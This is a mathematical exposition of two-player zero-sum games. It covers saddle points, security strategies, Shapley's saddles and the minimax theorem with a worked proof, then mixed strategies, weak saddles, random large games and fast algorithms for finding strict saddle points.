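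Other games have a saddle point even though no row or column dominates another, as in the game with Middle and Centre. Dominance doesn't remove any rows or columns in the running example either.

Shapley proposed a substitute for the saddle point in such games. Take a block of rows and columns such that, for each row outside it, some row inside does strictly better against every column in the block, and the same holds for columns with the roles reversed. The smallest such block is the game's "saddle". Every finite game has exactly one, defined without any randomising, and a saddle of a single cell is an ordinary saddle point. But the saddle may not narrow the choice of strategies at all, and in the running example it is the whole matrix.

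### Taking turns with everything in view

A game has perfect information if the players move one at a time and each sees every earlier move, as in chess. Ernst Zermelo argued in 1913 that in chess either one side can force a win or both sides can force at least a draw. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every finite game with perfect information has an equilibrium in pure strategies, which in a zero-sum game is a saddle point.

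The proof works backwards from the last decision in each line of play. The player who moves there picks the result they prefer, so we can replace the decision with its payoff. Repeating this step for earlier decisions eventually leaves one number at the start of the game. By making these choices, the row player guarantees receiving at least that number, and the column player guarantees paying at most that number. The lower value is therefore at least as large as the upper value, and since it can never be larger, the two are equal.

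Suppose the column player moves first in the running example and the row player sees the move. The row player then has four pure strategies, because each strategy must specify a response to Left and a response to Right.

| Row player's plan | Left | Right | Lowest in row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Top | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Bottom | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Top after Left, Bottom after Right | 3 | 1 | 1 |
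| Bottom after Left, Top after Right | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Highest in column** | 3 | 1 | |

The lower and upper values are both 1, and the third plan together with Right is a saddle point. The third plan dominates the other three, but it is unavailable when the players choose simultaneously, because a player can't make their move depend on one they can't see. Only the first two rows then remain, and they contain the cycle.

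Turn-taking guarantees a saddle point whatever the payments are. Gurvich and Naumova discuss this in terms of game forms, which are tables of outcomes without payoffs. A two-by-two game form has a saddle point for every choice of zero-sum payoffs only if one of its rows or columns has the same outcome in both cells. The running example with simultaneous moves has four different outcomes, so its rules cannot guarantee a saddle point, though some payments would give it one.

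*Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, 2025) studies games in which only one player can act in each situation, but the same player may act several times in a row and chance may affect what happens next. It shows that under mild conditions these games have saddle points in pure strategies, and that the strategies are also security strategies. A saddle point in pure strategies may still be missing when players move in turn but the earlier move stays hidden, as with choices sealed in envelopes.

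### Smooth payoffs are not enough

A saddle point in pure strategies can be missing even when players can adjust their choices gradually, rather than choosing from a few separate actions. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) give a simple example in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* The row player chooses any number *x*, the column player chooses any number *y*, and the payment is sin(*x* + *y*), which varies smoothly between −1 and 1.

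For every *y*, the row player can choose an *x* that makes the sum equal to π/2, where the sine is 1, so the upper value is 1. For every *x*, the column player can choose a *y* that makes the sum equal to −π/2, where the sine is −1, so the lower value is −1. The gap is 2, the largest possible when every payment lies between −1 and 1. There is no saddle point, because the payment there would have to be 1 to satisfy the row player and −1 to satisfy the column player.

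Jin and colleagues show that the game does not even have a local equilibrium, a point where neither player can gain by a small change. At such a point, the payment's slope would have to be zero in both directions, which happens only where the payment is 1 or −1. But any small change by the column player lowers a payment of 1, and any small change by the row player raises a payment of −1.

The game still has no saddle point if both players must choose between 0 and 2π, because the sine repeats every 2π. When the ranges are bounded and include their endpoints, a continuous payoff ensures that each player has a security strategy, but here every choice is one, as in matching pennies. A payoff that was also concave in the row player's choice and convex in the column player's would guarantee a saddle point on such ranges, but the sine is concave in some places and convex in others. If the row player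 may choose only 0 or π, and the column player only π/2 or 3π/2, the four payments are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which is matching pennies.

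## When do security strategies form a Nash equilibrium?

In the game with Middle and Centre, the players' security strategies form a saddle point because the lower and upper values are equal. In the running example these values differ, so the security strategies, Top and Right, do not form an equilibrium.

### The theorem and its proof

The result applies to every two-player zero-sum game in which both players have a security strategy, whether they choose from a short list of actions, all the numbers in a range, or complete plans for a long game.

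A row strategy's floor is the lowest payment it can lead to, and a column strategy's ceiling is the highest payment it can lead to. The row player's security strategy has the highest floor, which is the lower value, and the column player's has the lowest ceiling, which is the upper value. If a row strategy has infinitely many possible payments and no lowest one, its floor is the largest number that the payments never fall below. Similarly, if a column strategy has no highest payment, its ceiling is the smallest number that the payments never exceed.

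A row strategy *r* and a column strategy *c* form a saddle point if and only if both are security strategies and the lower value equals the upper value.

Suppose that *r* and *c* form a saddle point with payment *v*.

1. The column player cannot lower the payment by leaving *c*, so *v* is the lowest payment that *r* can lead to. The floor of *r* is *v*.
2. The row player cannot raise the payment by leaving *r*, so the ceiling of *c* is *v*.
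3. Every row strategy gets at most *v* against *c*, so none has a floor above *v*. This makes *r* a security strategy and *v* the lower value.
4. Every column strategy pays at least *v* against *r*, so none has a ceiling below *v*. This makes *c* a security strategy and *v* the upper value.

Now suppose that *r* and *c* are security strategies and that the lower and upper values both equal *v*.

1. The floor of *r* is the lower value and the ceiling of *c* is the upper value, so both are *v*.
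2. The payment when *r* meets *c* is at least the floor of *r* and at most the ceiling of *c*, so it is *v*.
3. Every column strategy pays at least *v* against *r*, so the column player cannot gain by leaving *c*.
4. Every row strategy gets at most *v* against *c*, so the row player cannot gain by leaving *r*.

Neither player can gain by switching alone, so *r* and *c* form a saddle point.

The first half of the proof needs the game to be zero-sum. We infer from the column player's refusal to leave *c* that the payment is as low as possible, which follows only if the column player wants a low payment. The second half needs the two values to be equal, and Baez's *Game Theory (Part 18)* proves it only under that assumption. In the running example, the floor of Top is 0 and the ceiling of Right is 1, so the second half shows only that the payment is at least 0 and at most 1.

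The theorem connects two ideas of good play. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) contrasts worst-case reasoning, which one player can do alone, with stability, which is a property of a pair of strategies. The theorem also extends the shortcut of comparing row minima with column maxima beyond matrices, without checking pairs of strategies for profitable switches.

### Equal values without security strategies

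Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2025), in *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games*, prove a version of the theorem for arbitrary sets of strategies, and they warn that equal values are not enough if a player has no security strategy. An example is the earlier game in which the row player names any number below 1 and receives it, if the column player has no choice to make. The row player can guarantee any amount below 1, and the column player can keep the payoff to at most 1, so both values are 1 if the definitions allow limits. But the game has no equilibrium, because there is no highest number to name.

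Many texts use the term "optimal strategies" here. *Saddle point in game theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, states that a saddle point exists exactly when the players have optimal strategies. Dimou (2023), in *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs*, defines an optimal strategy as one that guarantees the value of the game, so the definition applies only to games that have a value. Under this definition, Top in the running example is a security strategy but not an optimal one.

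### Several saddle points

All saddle points of a matrix have the same payoff. The theorem extends this to games with any strategy sets, since the payoff at every saddle point equals the common value.

Saddle points are also interchangeable. Suppose *r* and *c* form one saddle point, and *r*′ and *c*′ form another. All four are security strategies and both saddle points have the same value, so *r* and *c*′ also form a saddle point, as do *r*′ and *c*. Each player can therefore pick any of their security strategies without knowing which one the opponent has picked. In games that are not zero-sum, two players who aim at different equilibria may end up in neither.

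If a matrix has a saddle point, its saddle points are exactly the cells where a security row crosses a security column, so the number of saddle points is the number of security rows times the number of security columns.

This corrects a claim in LaValle's textbook. *Saddle points* states that a game with more than one saddle point has at least four. LaValle pictures each saddle point at the centre of a plus sign made of its row and its column. Two plus signs cross at two further cells, which are saddle points as well. That is right if the original two are in different rows and different columns, as they are in LaValle's example. But two saddle points can share a row:

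| | Left | Right | Lowest in row |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Highest in column** | 0 | 0 | |

Top is the only security row, and both columns are security columns, so this game has exactly two saddle points. A game can have three in the same way, with one security row and three security columns.

A cell's payoff can equal the value of the game without the cell being a saddle point. In the game with rows (0, 0) and (−1, 5), the value is 0 and the only saddle point is (Top, Left). The payoff at (Top, Right) is also 0, and Right is a best response to Top, but the row player would answer Right with Bottom and win 5. A column player who is sure the row player will choose Top is indifferent between Left and Right, but one who has any doubt prefers Left, because the most they can lose is 0 with Left and 5 with Right.

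### What a gap takes away

If the lower and upper values differ, the theorem implies that no pair of strategies, including security strategies, is a saddle point. When both players use security strategies and the payment is above the lower value, the column player can reduce it to that value by switching strategies. If the payment is below the upper value, the row player can raise it to that value by switching. At least one player can therefore gain by switching, because the payment cannot equal both values.

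Both are true in an example from Bialas (2005), in *IE675 Game Theory*:

| | Left | Centre | Right | Lowest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −4 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| **Highest in column** | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

The security strategies, Bottom and Left, give a payoff of −1, which is between the lower value of −2 and the upper value of 0. The row player would rather play Middle against Left, and the column player would rather play Centre against Bottom.

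Bialas follows the players' reasoning from there. The row player expects Left and so prefers Middle. The column player foresees this and prefers Right. If we continue, the row player moves to Top, the column player goes back to Left, and the row player returns to Middle. The reasoning never leads back to Bottom, the row player's security strategy, because Bottom is not a best response to any single column.

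As matching pennies showed, different pairs of security strategies can pay different amounts when there is a gap. This can happen even if one player has only one security strategy:

| | Left | Centre | Right | Lowest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Highest in column** | 2 | 3 | 1 | |

The lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1. Both rows are security strategies because each guarantees a payoff of at least 0, but Right is the column player's only security strategy. Against Right, Top gives a payoff of 1 and Bottom gives 0, so the row player's choice between the two security strategies determines whether the payoff equals the upper or the lower value.

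The row player cannot break the tie by predicting the opponent's choice, because this leads into the same kind of circle as before. Top does better against Right, but a column player who expects Top will choose Left and lose nothing, and a row player who foresees Left will choose Bottom and win 2. LaValle notes in *Randomized Strategies* that players who meet repeatedly may switch between their security strategies, which makes the results fluctuate. Here, a row player who alternates between the rows would receive 1 and 0 in turn as long as the column player stays with Right.

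A gap between the lower and upper values can even leave a player with no guidance. Afiouni and colleagues describe a contest over two battlefields in which the row player has two units of troops, the column player has one, and each may divide them in any proportion. On each battlefield, the row player wins the amount by which their force exceeds the opponent's, or nothing if it is smaller. Afiouni and colleagues calculate a lower value of 1 and an upper value of 1.5.

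Every division of the row player's troops has a worst-case payoff of exactly 1, so all of them are security strategies. The column player's only security strategy is to send half a unit to each battlefield. Against it, the row player wins 1 by dividing the troops evenly and 1.5 by sending both units to the same battlefield. Other divisions win amounts from 1 to 1.5.

### In what sense security strategies replace an equilibrium

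Yanovskaya notes in *Minimax principle* that when the lower and upper values are equal, neither player can profit by deviating, and each has a guarantee equal to the value of the game. Without a saddle point, security strategies still guarantee each player's security level, but at least one player can profit by deviating.

Without a saddle point, the players' security strategies still limit their losses, but these guarantees no longer determine what the game is worth. In a game with a saddle point, the row player can secure *v* and the column player can prevent anything more, so the game is worth *v* to the row player. In the running example, the row player can secure 0, but the column player can only guarantee paying at most 1. The guarantees therefore show only that a fair price for playing as the row player is somewhere from 0 to 1.

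Whether security strategies form an equilibrium matters to a player who has a belief about what the opponent will do. If the game has a saddle point, a player who correctly expects the opponent to use a security strategy can do no better than to use one too. Without a saddle point, at least one player can do better with a different strategy. In the running example, the row player's security strategy is Top, but a row player who is confident that the column player will use the security strategy Right should play Bottom.

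For the same reason, security strategies do not give a prediction that both players could believe. A row player who trusted a forecast of Top and Right would choose Bottom. The forecast could still come true if both players consider only worst cases and don't try to predict each other's choices, but the matrix doesn't show whether they reason this way. Even knowing that both players will use security strategies may not be enough to predict the payment, as in the game where it could be 0 or 1.

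These losses are small if the gap is small. When both players use security strategies, their regrets add up to the gap, so neither can gain more than the gap by switching. Schmid describes a weaker kind of equilibrium, the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching. Every pair of security strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε equal to the gap.

If we change the 0 in the running example to 0.99, the rows become (3, 0.99) and (−1, 1). The security strategies are still Top and Right, and the gap is now 0.01. The pair is still not an equilibrium, because the row player could gain 0.01 by switching to Bottom, but few people would bother to switch when they risk losing 1 if the column player chooses Left.

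If the gap is large, however, no pair of pure strategies is close to an equilibrium. The two players' regrets at any such pair add up to at least the gap, so at least one player could gain at least half the gap by switching.

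## How does randomising close the gap?

Suppose the row player in the running example tosses a fair coin and plays Top on heads and Bottom on tails. The column player knows this but can't see how the coin lands. If the column player chooses Left, the row player gets 3 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 1. If the column player chooses Right, the row player gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 1/2. So the row player gets an average of at least 1/2 whatever the column player does, while Top alone guarantees only 0.

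The coin helps because the column player wants to answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left, but now has to choose one answer for both.

### Expected payoffs and mixed security strategies

Suppose that both players use mixed strategies. If the row player plays row *i* with probability *pᵢ* and the column player independently plays column *j* with probability *qⱼ*, the cell where they cross comes up with probability *pᵢqⱼ*. The expected payoff is the average payment over all the cells, weighted by these probabilities:

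expected payoff = Σᵢ Σⱼ *pᵢ* *qⱼ* *a*(*i*, *j*)

The row player's mixed security strategy maximises the lowest expected payoff the row player can get, whatever the column player does. The column player's mixed security strategy minimises the highest expected payoff the row player can get. These two guarantees are the lower and upper values in mixed strategies.

A player only needs to check a guarantee against the opponent's pure strategies, even though the opponent has infinitely many mixes. As LaValle (2020) explains in *Computation of randomized saddle points*, once one player's mix is fixed, the expected payoff from any mixed reply is a weighted average of the payoffs from the pure replies. That average can't be lower than the lowest of those payoffs or higher than the highest.

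Randomising can't weaken either player's guarantee, because a pure strategy is a mix that gives one action a probability of 1. So the lower value in mixed strategies is at least the pure lower value, and the upper value in mixed strategies is at most the pure upper value. In the running example, both mixed values lie between 0 and 1.

### Solving the running example

Let *p* be the probability that the row player plays Top. Their expected payoff is 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 against Left and 1 − *p* against Right. Plotted against *p*, the first is a straight line rising from −1 to 3, and the second is a straight line falling from 1 to 0. The row player's guarantee at each *p* is the height of the lower line.

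| Probability of Top | Against Left | Against Right | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1/5 | −1/5 | 4/5 | −1/5 |
| 2/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 3/5 | 7/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4/5 | 11/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee peaks at 3/5, where the lines cross, so the row player should play Top with probability *p* = 2/5 and Bottom with probability 3/5. Mixing can help even if the probabilities aren't exact, since any *p* between 1/4 and 1 guarantees more than 0.

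Now let *q* be the probability that the column player chooses Left. The expected payment is 3*q* against Top and 1 − 2*q* against Bottom, and the column player wants to minimise the larger of the two. The larger payment is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at *q* = 1/5. By playing Left with probability 1/5 and Right with probability 4/5, the column player pays an average of 3/5 whatever the row player does.

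The row player can guarantee an average payoff of at least 3/5, and the column player can guarantee paying at most 3/5 on average. This closes the gap, so the game's value is 3/5, and the two mixes form a saddle point by the theorem of the previous section.

LaValle solves the same matrix for a row player who wants to minimise the payoff, and gets the same probabilities. This is because, where a rising line crosses a falling line, the smaller of the two values is at its highest and the larger is at its lowest.

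The guarantee of 3/5 applies only to the expected payoff, whereas always playing Top guarantees the row player at least 0 in every play. A row player who uses the mixed security strategy loses 1 whenever Bottom meets Left. This happens 12% of the time if the column player also uses a mixed security strategy. If the column player always chooses Left, it happens 60% of the time, though the row player wins 3 the other 40% of the time.

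### Why equalising works

The row player's best mix gives the same expected payoff against Left as against Right. If the two payoffs differed, the column player could choose the column with the lower one, so the row player would be guaranteed only that amount. The row player could then raise the guarantee by shifting some probability to the row that does better against that column. This shift lowers the expected payoff against the other column, so it stops helping when the two are equal.

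Equalising doesn't always give the best guarantee. In the game with rows (3, 2) and (0, 1), a fair coin gives the row player 3/2 against either column, but Top alone guarantees 2. Here both lines rise with the probability of Top, so the row player should raise it past the point where they cross. In a two-by-two game without a saddle point, both numbers on one diagonal are larger than both on the other, so one line rises and the other falls.

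In larger games, a security strategy equalises only some of the opponent's options. In the card game from the first section, the row player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3 and the column player pays one unit for each guess needed to find it. With pure strategies, the row player can guarantee 1 and the column player can hold the payment to 2. Raghavan gives the value as 9/5. The row player achieves it by picking cards 1 and 3 with probability 2/5 each and card 2 with probability 1/5:

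| Order of guessing | Expected number of guesses | Column player's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 9/5 | 1/5 |
| 2, then the right card | 9/5 | 3/5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 9/5 | 1/5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 |

Against the row player's mix, the three orders that the column player uses each have an expected loss of 9/5. The other two have a higher expected loss, so the column player avoids them. The column player's mix gives the row player an expected payoff of 9/5 from each of the three cards.

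In every finite zero-sum game, when a player uses a security strategy, each action that the opponent plays with positive probability in any of their own security strategies gives the player exactly the value of the game. Each of these actions gives the player at least the value, and their average payoff equals the value, so none can give more. Jonasson (2004), in *On the Optimal Strategy in a Random Game*, calls mixed strategies that make a set of the opponent's actions equally good "equalizing strategies".

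### Von Neumann's theorem

The minimax theorem states that the lower and upper values in mixed strategies are equal for every finite matrix:

max over *p* of minⱼ Σᵢ *pᵢ* *a*(*i*, *j*) = min over *q* of maxᵢ Σⱼ *qⱼ* *a*(*i*, *j*)

As with the pure formulas, the row player goes first in the game on the left side, and the column player goes first in the game on the right. Lipton and Young explain the theorem in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* as meaning that going first and revealing one's mixed strategy is no disadvantage.

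Von Neumann later wrote that without the minimax theorem "there could be no theory of games" (quoted in Baez, *Game Theory (Part 20)*). Mathematicians have since found many other proofs, and Raghavan lists some by Ville (1938), Kakutani (1941), Loomis (1946), Nash (1950) and Owen (1970).

### A proof with a picture

The following proof uses the fact that a straight line can separate two convex sets that don't meet. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The University of Warwick's (2017) lecture slides on the theorem use the same fact.

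Each row of the matrix gives a point, with one coordinate for each column. In the running example, Top is the point (3, 0) and Bottom is the point (−1, 1). A mix of the two rows is a point on the segment between them, and playing Top with probability 2/5 gives the point (3/5, 3/5). With three rows, the mixes usually fill a triangle, and with more rows they can fill a larger shape. We call the shape formed by all the mixes the region. The row player's guarantee from a mix is the smallest coordinate of its point.

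Let *v* be the lower value in mixed strategies, and let *w* be any number greater than *v*. The region doesn't meet the quadrant of points whose coordinates are all at least *w*, because a mix whose point lay in that quadrant would guarantee the row player at least *w*, and *v* is the most the row player can guarantee.

1. **Find the closest pair.** Let *c* be a point in the region and *d* a point in the quadrant that are as close together as possible. Such a pair exists because the row player has finitely many actions, which makes the region bounded and means that it includes its own edges.
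2. **Separate the two sets.** Draw a line through *c* at right angles to the segment from *c* to *d*. No point of the region lies on the same side as *d*. If one did, the segment from *c* to that point would be in the region, because the region is convex, and points near its start would be closer to *d* than *c* is. In the same way, the quadrant lies entirely beyond a parallel line through *d*.
3. **Check the signs.** The direction from *c* to *d* has no negative coordinate. If one were negative, we could increase that coordinate of a point in the quadrant until the point crossed back over the line. This step works because the quadrant has no upper limit.
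4. **Turn the direction into a mix.** Divide the coordinates of the direction by their sum. The results are non-negative and add up to 1, so they are probabilities that the column player can use. With these weights, every point in the region has a lower average than every point in the quadrant. The corner of the quadrant has an average of *w*, so the column player's mix keeps the expected payoff below *w* whatever the row player does.

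Since *w* can be as close to *v* as we like, the upper value can't be greater than *v*. It can't be less than *v* either, because the column player can't hold the payoff below what the row player can guarantee. So the two values are equal. With more than two columns, a plane or hyperplane replaces the line, but the steps are the same.

In the running example, the separating line runs parallel to the segment from (3, 0) to (−1, 1). Every point (*x*, *y*) on that segment satisfies *x* + 4*y* = 3, so (1, 4) is perpendicular to it. Dividing by 5 gives the column player's probabilities, 1/5 and 4/5. The proof therefore gives the column player's strategy as well as showing that it exists.

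The second step fails if the row player has only pure strategies. The region is then the two points (3, 0) and (−1, 1), and the pure lower value is 0. Neither point has both coordinates above 0, but much of the segment between them does, so no line can separate the two points from the whole quadrant. Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, stresses the role of convexity and notes that a set of two separate numbers, such as −1 and 1, isn't convex. Mixing matters because it adds the segment between the two points, which makes the region convex.

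The closest-pair argument for separating the sets also appears in Vervoort's *Blackwell Games*. That argument relies on distances having an exact minimum, which requires the real numbers. *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination* (2024) avoids this requirement by writing down all the inequalities that the two mixes and the value must satisfy, removing the unknowns one at a time, and checking that the remaining inequalities can all hold. This method needs only fractions, so a game whose payoffs are whole numbers or fractions has a value that is a fraction and security strategies whose probabilities are fractions.

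### The opponent may know the probabilities but not the draw

According to *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015), the players' guarantees hold even if each knows the other's strategy, meaning the other's probabilities. A column player who knows that the row player plays Top with probability 2/5 still pays 3/5 on average with either column.

A column player who sees the result of the draw can do much better by answering Top with Right and Bottom with Left. The row player then gets 0 with probability 2/5 and −1 with probability 3/5, for an average of −3/5, which is worse than the 0 from always playing Top. So a player should use a pure security strategy if the opponent can see the choice, and a mixed one if the opponent can see only the probabilities.

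The draw also has to be unpredictable. A row player who repeats the sequence Top, Bottom, Top, Bottom, Bottom plays Top exactly 2/5 of the time, but an opponent who notices the pattern knows every choice in advance.

LaValle writes in *Extending the formulation* that players who randomise will not experience regret. This is true if regret means wishing for a different strategy against the opponent's probabilities, since neither player could have done better on average. But he adds in his introduction to randomised strategies that regret is still possible in a single trial. In the running example, when both players use their mixed security strategies, the row player's regret about the opponent's actual choice averages 4/5 and the column player's averages 6/5. The total is 2, compared with 1 when both use their pure security strategies. Each player's average regret is also what they would gain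 on average by seeing the other's draw before choosing, so secrecy matters here too.

### Payoffs must be utilities that can be averaged

Mixed security strategies depend on the sizes of the matrix entries, not only on their ranking as pure ones do. Changing the 3 in the running example to another number greater than 1 keeps the ranking the same, and the pure lower and upper values remain 0 and 1.

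| Payoff for Top and Left | Probability of Top | Probability of Left | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 30 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 15/16 |
| 300 | 1/151 | 1/302 | 150/151 |

The row player chooses the probability of Top so that Left and Right give the column player the same expected loss. As the prize for Top grows, a smaller chance of Top is enough to deter Left, so the row player uses Top less often. With a prize of 30, the players choose Top and Left together only once in 512 games on average. The row player benefits mainly because the prize deters the column player from choosing Left, which lets the row player win 1 with Bottom most of the time.

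If we know only the ranking of the payoffs and that the middle two are 0 and 1, the value could be any number between 0 and 1. Raising the 3 far enough brings the value close to 1, and lowering the −1 far enough brings it close to 0. So a player who can say which outcomes are better, but not by how much, can't work out a mixed security strategy.

The payoffs must therefore be utilities, meaning numbers chosen so that each player always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Amounts of money may not qualify. Suppose two cautious people play rock, paper, scissors for $10,000. Each would rather have a certain tie than a fair gamble between winning and losing $10,000. In a zero-sum game, the players must have opposite preferences, including between gambles. These two both prefer the tie, so their game is zero-sum in money but not in utility, and the minimax theorem doesn't apply.

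Brandt and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's objection that the law of large numbers doesn't apply to a game played only once, so it isn't clear why a player should care about the average. The objection is strong against LaValle's reading of an expected payoff as the long-run average over many repeated games. It is weaker if the payoffs are utilities built from the player's own choices between gambles, because a higher average then means the player prefers that gamble, even in a single game. But this requires the player's choices to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and Brandt and colleagues note that critics find those axioms demanding.

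### An alternative for players who have only rankings

Shapley's saddles, the blocks of rows and columns introduced earlier, depend only on how the payoffs are ranked. Those were strict saddles, in which each action outside the block is strictly worse than some action inside it. In a weak saddle, the inside action need only be at least as good, and no smaller block within the saddle meets this condition.

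Brandt and colleagues illustrate this with the following game:

| | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 | Col 4 | Col 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Row 4** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

No row or column dominates another, so we can't delete any dominated actions. But rows 1 and 2 with columns 1, 2 and 3 form a weak saddle, where each player's restriction to these actions justifies the other's. If the column player uses only those three columns, row 2 is at least as good as row 3, and row 1 is exactly as good as row 4. If the row player uses only rows 1 and 2, column 2 is at least as good for the column player as column 4, and column 1 is at least as good as column 5.

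A game can have several weak saddles. Brandt and colleagues prove that they are interchangeable, so the rows of one and the columns of another also form a weak saddle. They also prove that all the weak saddles contain the same numbers in the same arrangement, apart from the order of the rows and columns. They call these results the ordinal minimax theorem because saddle points in mixed strategies are also interchangeable and all have the same value.

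The two approaches are compatible, since any equilibrium of the smaller game inside a weak saddle is also an equilibrium of the full game. In the example above, the row player plays row 1 with probability 2/3 and row 2 with probability 1/3, and the value is 4/3. The column player uses only columns 1 and 3, but column 2 is still in the weak saddle because the column player would use it under some other payoffs ranked in the same order.

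A weak saddle gives less guidance than a mixed strategy because it doesn't specify how to choose among its actions. In the running example, the only weak saddle is the whole matrix.

Weak saddles can also be harder to find. Brandt, Brill and Suksompong (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Weak Saddles in Zero-Sum Games* that finding one is NP-hard, even if the matrix contains only 0s and 1s. A fast method that worked for all games would therefore also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. There are fast methods for finding strict saddles and, through linear programming, mixed security strategies. So a player who knows only the rankings may face a harder calculation, despite needing less information.

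### How much does mixing gain in large games?

Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, study games with *n* actions for each player, whose payoffs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They prove that the standard deviation of the game's value is of order 1/*n*, as William Faris and Robert Maier had suggested from simulations in 1987. Jonasson had proved a weaker bound of order 1/√*n* in 2004. Because neither player has an advantage, the average value is 0, so the value of a typical large game is very close to 0.

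Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, finds that for large *n*, the standard deviation of the value is about π/2 times the standard deviation of the payoffs, divided by *n*. This is close to the 1.6/*n* that Faris and Maier estimated. Zhou's result holds for any payoff distribution that is symmetric about its mean and has a finite variance, including payoffs of 1 or −1 chosen by a coin toss.

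Cosson and Massoulié describe the bounds from pure strategies as "typically very loose". To see how loose, we can calculate the median of the pure lower value from the chance that a row contains no entry below a given level. The table compares this median with Zhou's formula and with the guarantee from playing every row with equal probability.

| Actions per player | Pure lower value | Guarantee from equal probabilities | Pure upper value | Standard deviation of the value |
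|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.72 | −0.47 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 100 | −1.66 | −0.25 | 1.66 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | −2.44 | −0.10 | 2.44 | 0.0016 |

The gap between the pure values grows with the size of the game, because a longer row is more likely to contain a very low number. Mixing counteracts this by averaging over many rows, which cancels out the extremes. When each player has 100 actions, playing every row with equal probability gives the row player about 85% of the gain from moving from the best pure strategy to the best mix, and choosing the probabilities well gives the rest.

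The best mix in a large random game uses about half of the actions. Jonasson proved this for the average, and Zhou showed that the number varies less than it would if a coin toss decided whether to include each action. The probabilities are uneven. By a common measure of concentration, the sum of the squared probabilities, the mix is as spread out as an equal mix of *n*/π actions, or about a third of all the actions.

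Having more actions than the opponent is an advantage. By a formula Thomas Cover published in 1966, a random game has a positive value about 85% of the time when the row player has 15 actions and the column player has 10. Cosson and Massoulié show that in large games, having about √*n* more actions than the opponent changes the average value by about as much as the value varies by chance.

Players may gain much less from mixing in real games. Cosson and Massoulié discuss games in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks its input, with the algorithm's running cost as the payoff. By the minimax theorem, the best randomised algorithm has the same expected cost on its worst input as the best deterministic algorithm has against the worst random choice of inputs. Computer scientists call this Yao's principle and use it to prove limits on what randomised algorithms can do.

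Many complexity theorists believe that any problem a certain kind of randomised algorithm can solve efficiently also has an efficient deterministic algorithm. If so, mixing gains little in games where one player picks an algorithm and the other picks an input, and Cosson and Massoulié infer that the matrices of these games must be very different from random ones. There might be far more algorithms than inputs, or for any two algorithms there might be a third whose payoffs lie between theirs. Either property would let a single pure strategy do about as well as a mixed one.

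## How are security strategies computed?

One pass over the matrix finds both players' pure security strategies and shows whether a saddle point exists, because these depend only on the row minima and column maxima. With *m* rows and *n* columns, this takes 2*mn* − 2 comparisons, or 19,998 for a 100 by 100 game.

### Finding a saddle point without reading every entry

A saddle point is strict if it is lower than every other number in its row and higher than every other number in its column. A matrix has at most one strict saddle point, and we can find it by reading only a small part of a large matrix.

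The main tool is a quick test of whether the saddle point lies below a number *s*. It follows a walk through the matrix from the top left entry, moving down from any entry below *s* and right from any other. If the walk leaves through the bottom, it has met an entry below *s* in every row, so the saddle point, as the lowest number in its row, must be below *s*. If the walk leaves through the right-hand side, it has met an entry of at least *s* in every column, so the saddle point, as the highest number in its column, must be at least *s*.

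The earlier game with rows (5, 1, 0), (4, 2, 6) and (−1, 0, 7) has a saddle point of 2. With *s* = 3, the walk visits 5, 1, 2 and 0 and leaves through the bottom. With *s* = 2, it visits 5, 1, 2 and 6 and leaves on the right. These two walks show that any saddle point must be at least 2 and less than 3. A walk never visits more than *m* + *n* − 1 entries.

In a square matrix, we can apply the test with *s* as the median of the diagonal entries. If the saddle point is below *s*, it can't be in a column with a diagonal entry of *s* or more, so we can delete those columns. If it is at least *s*, we can delete the rows with a diagonal entry below *s*. Repeating this shrinks the matrix quickly, but it may remove only rows or only columns and leave a long, thin strip. *An optimal deterministic algorithm for finding a strict saddlepoint* (Dallant, 2026) adds a step that shortens such strips. Each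 round then removes a fixed share of both dimensions, and the total time is proportional to *n* for an *n* by *n* matrix. The deletions can create a false saddle point, so we finish by comparing the candidate with the rest of its original row and column, which takes 2*n* − 2 comparisons.

No method can be faster by more than a constant factor, because any method has to make that final check. In 1988, the first method that didn't need to read the whole matrix ran in time proportional to about *n*^1.585. Two groups reached *n* log *n* in 1991. Dallant, Haagensen and colleagues came very close to *n* in *Finding the saddlepoint faster than sorting* (2023), and the same group reached it in *An Optimal Randomized Algorithm for Finding the Saddlepoint* (2024) with an algorithm that makes random choices.

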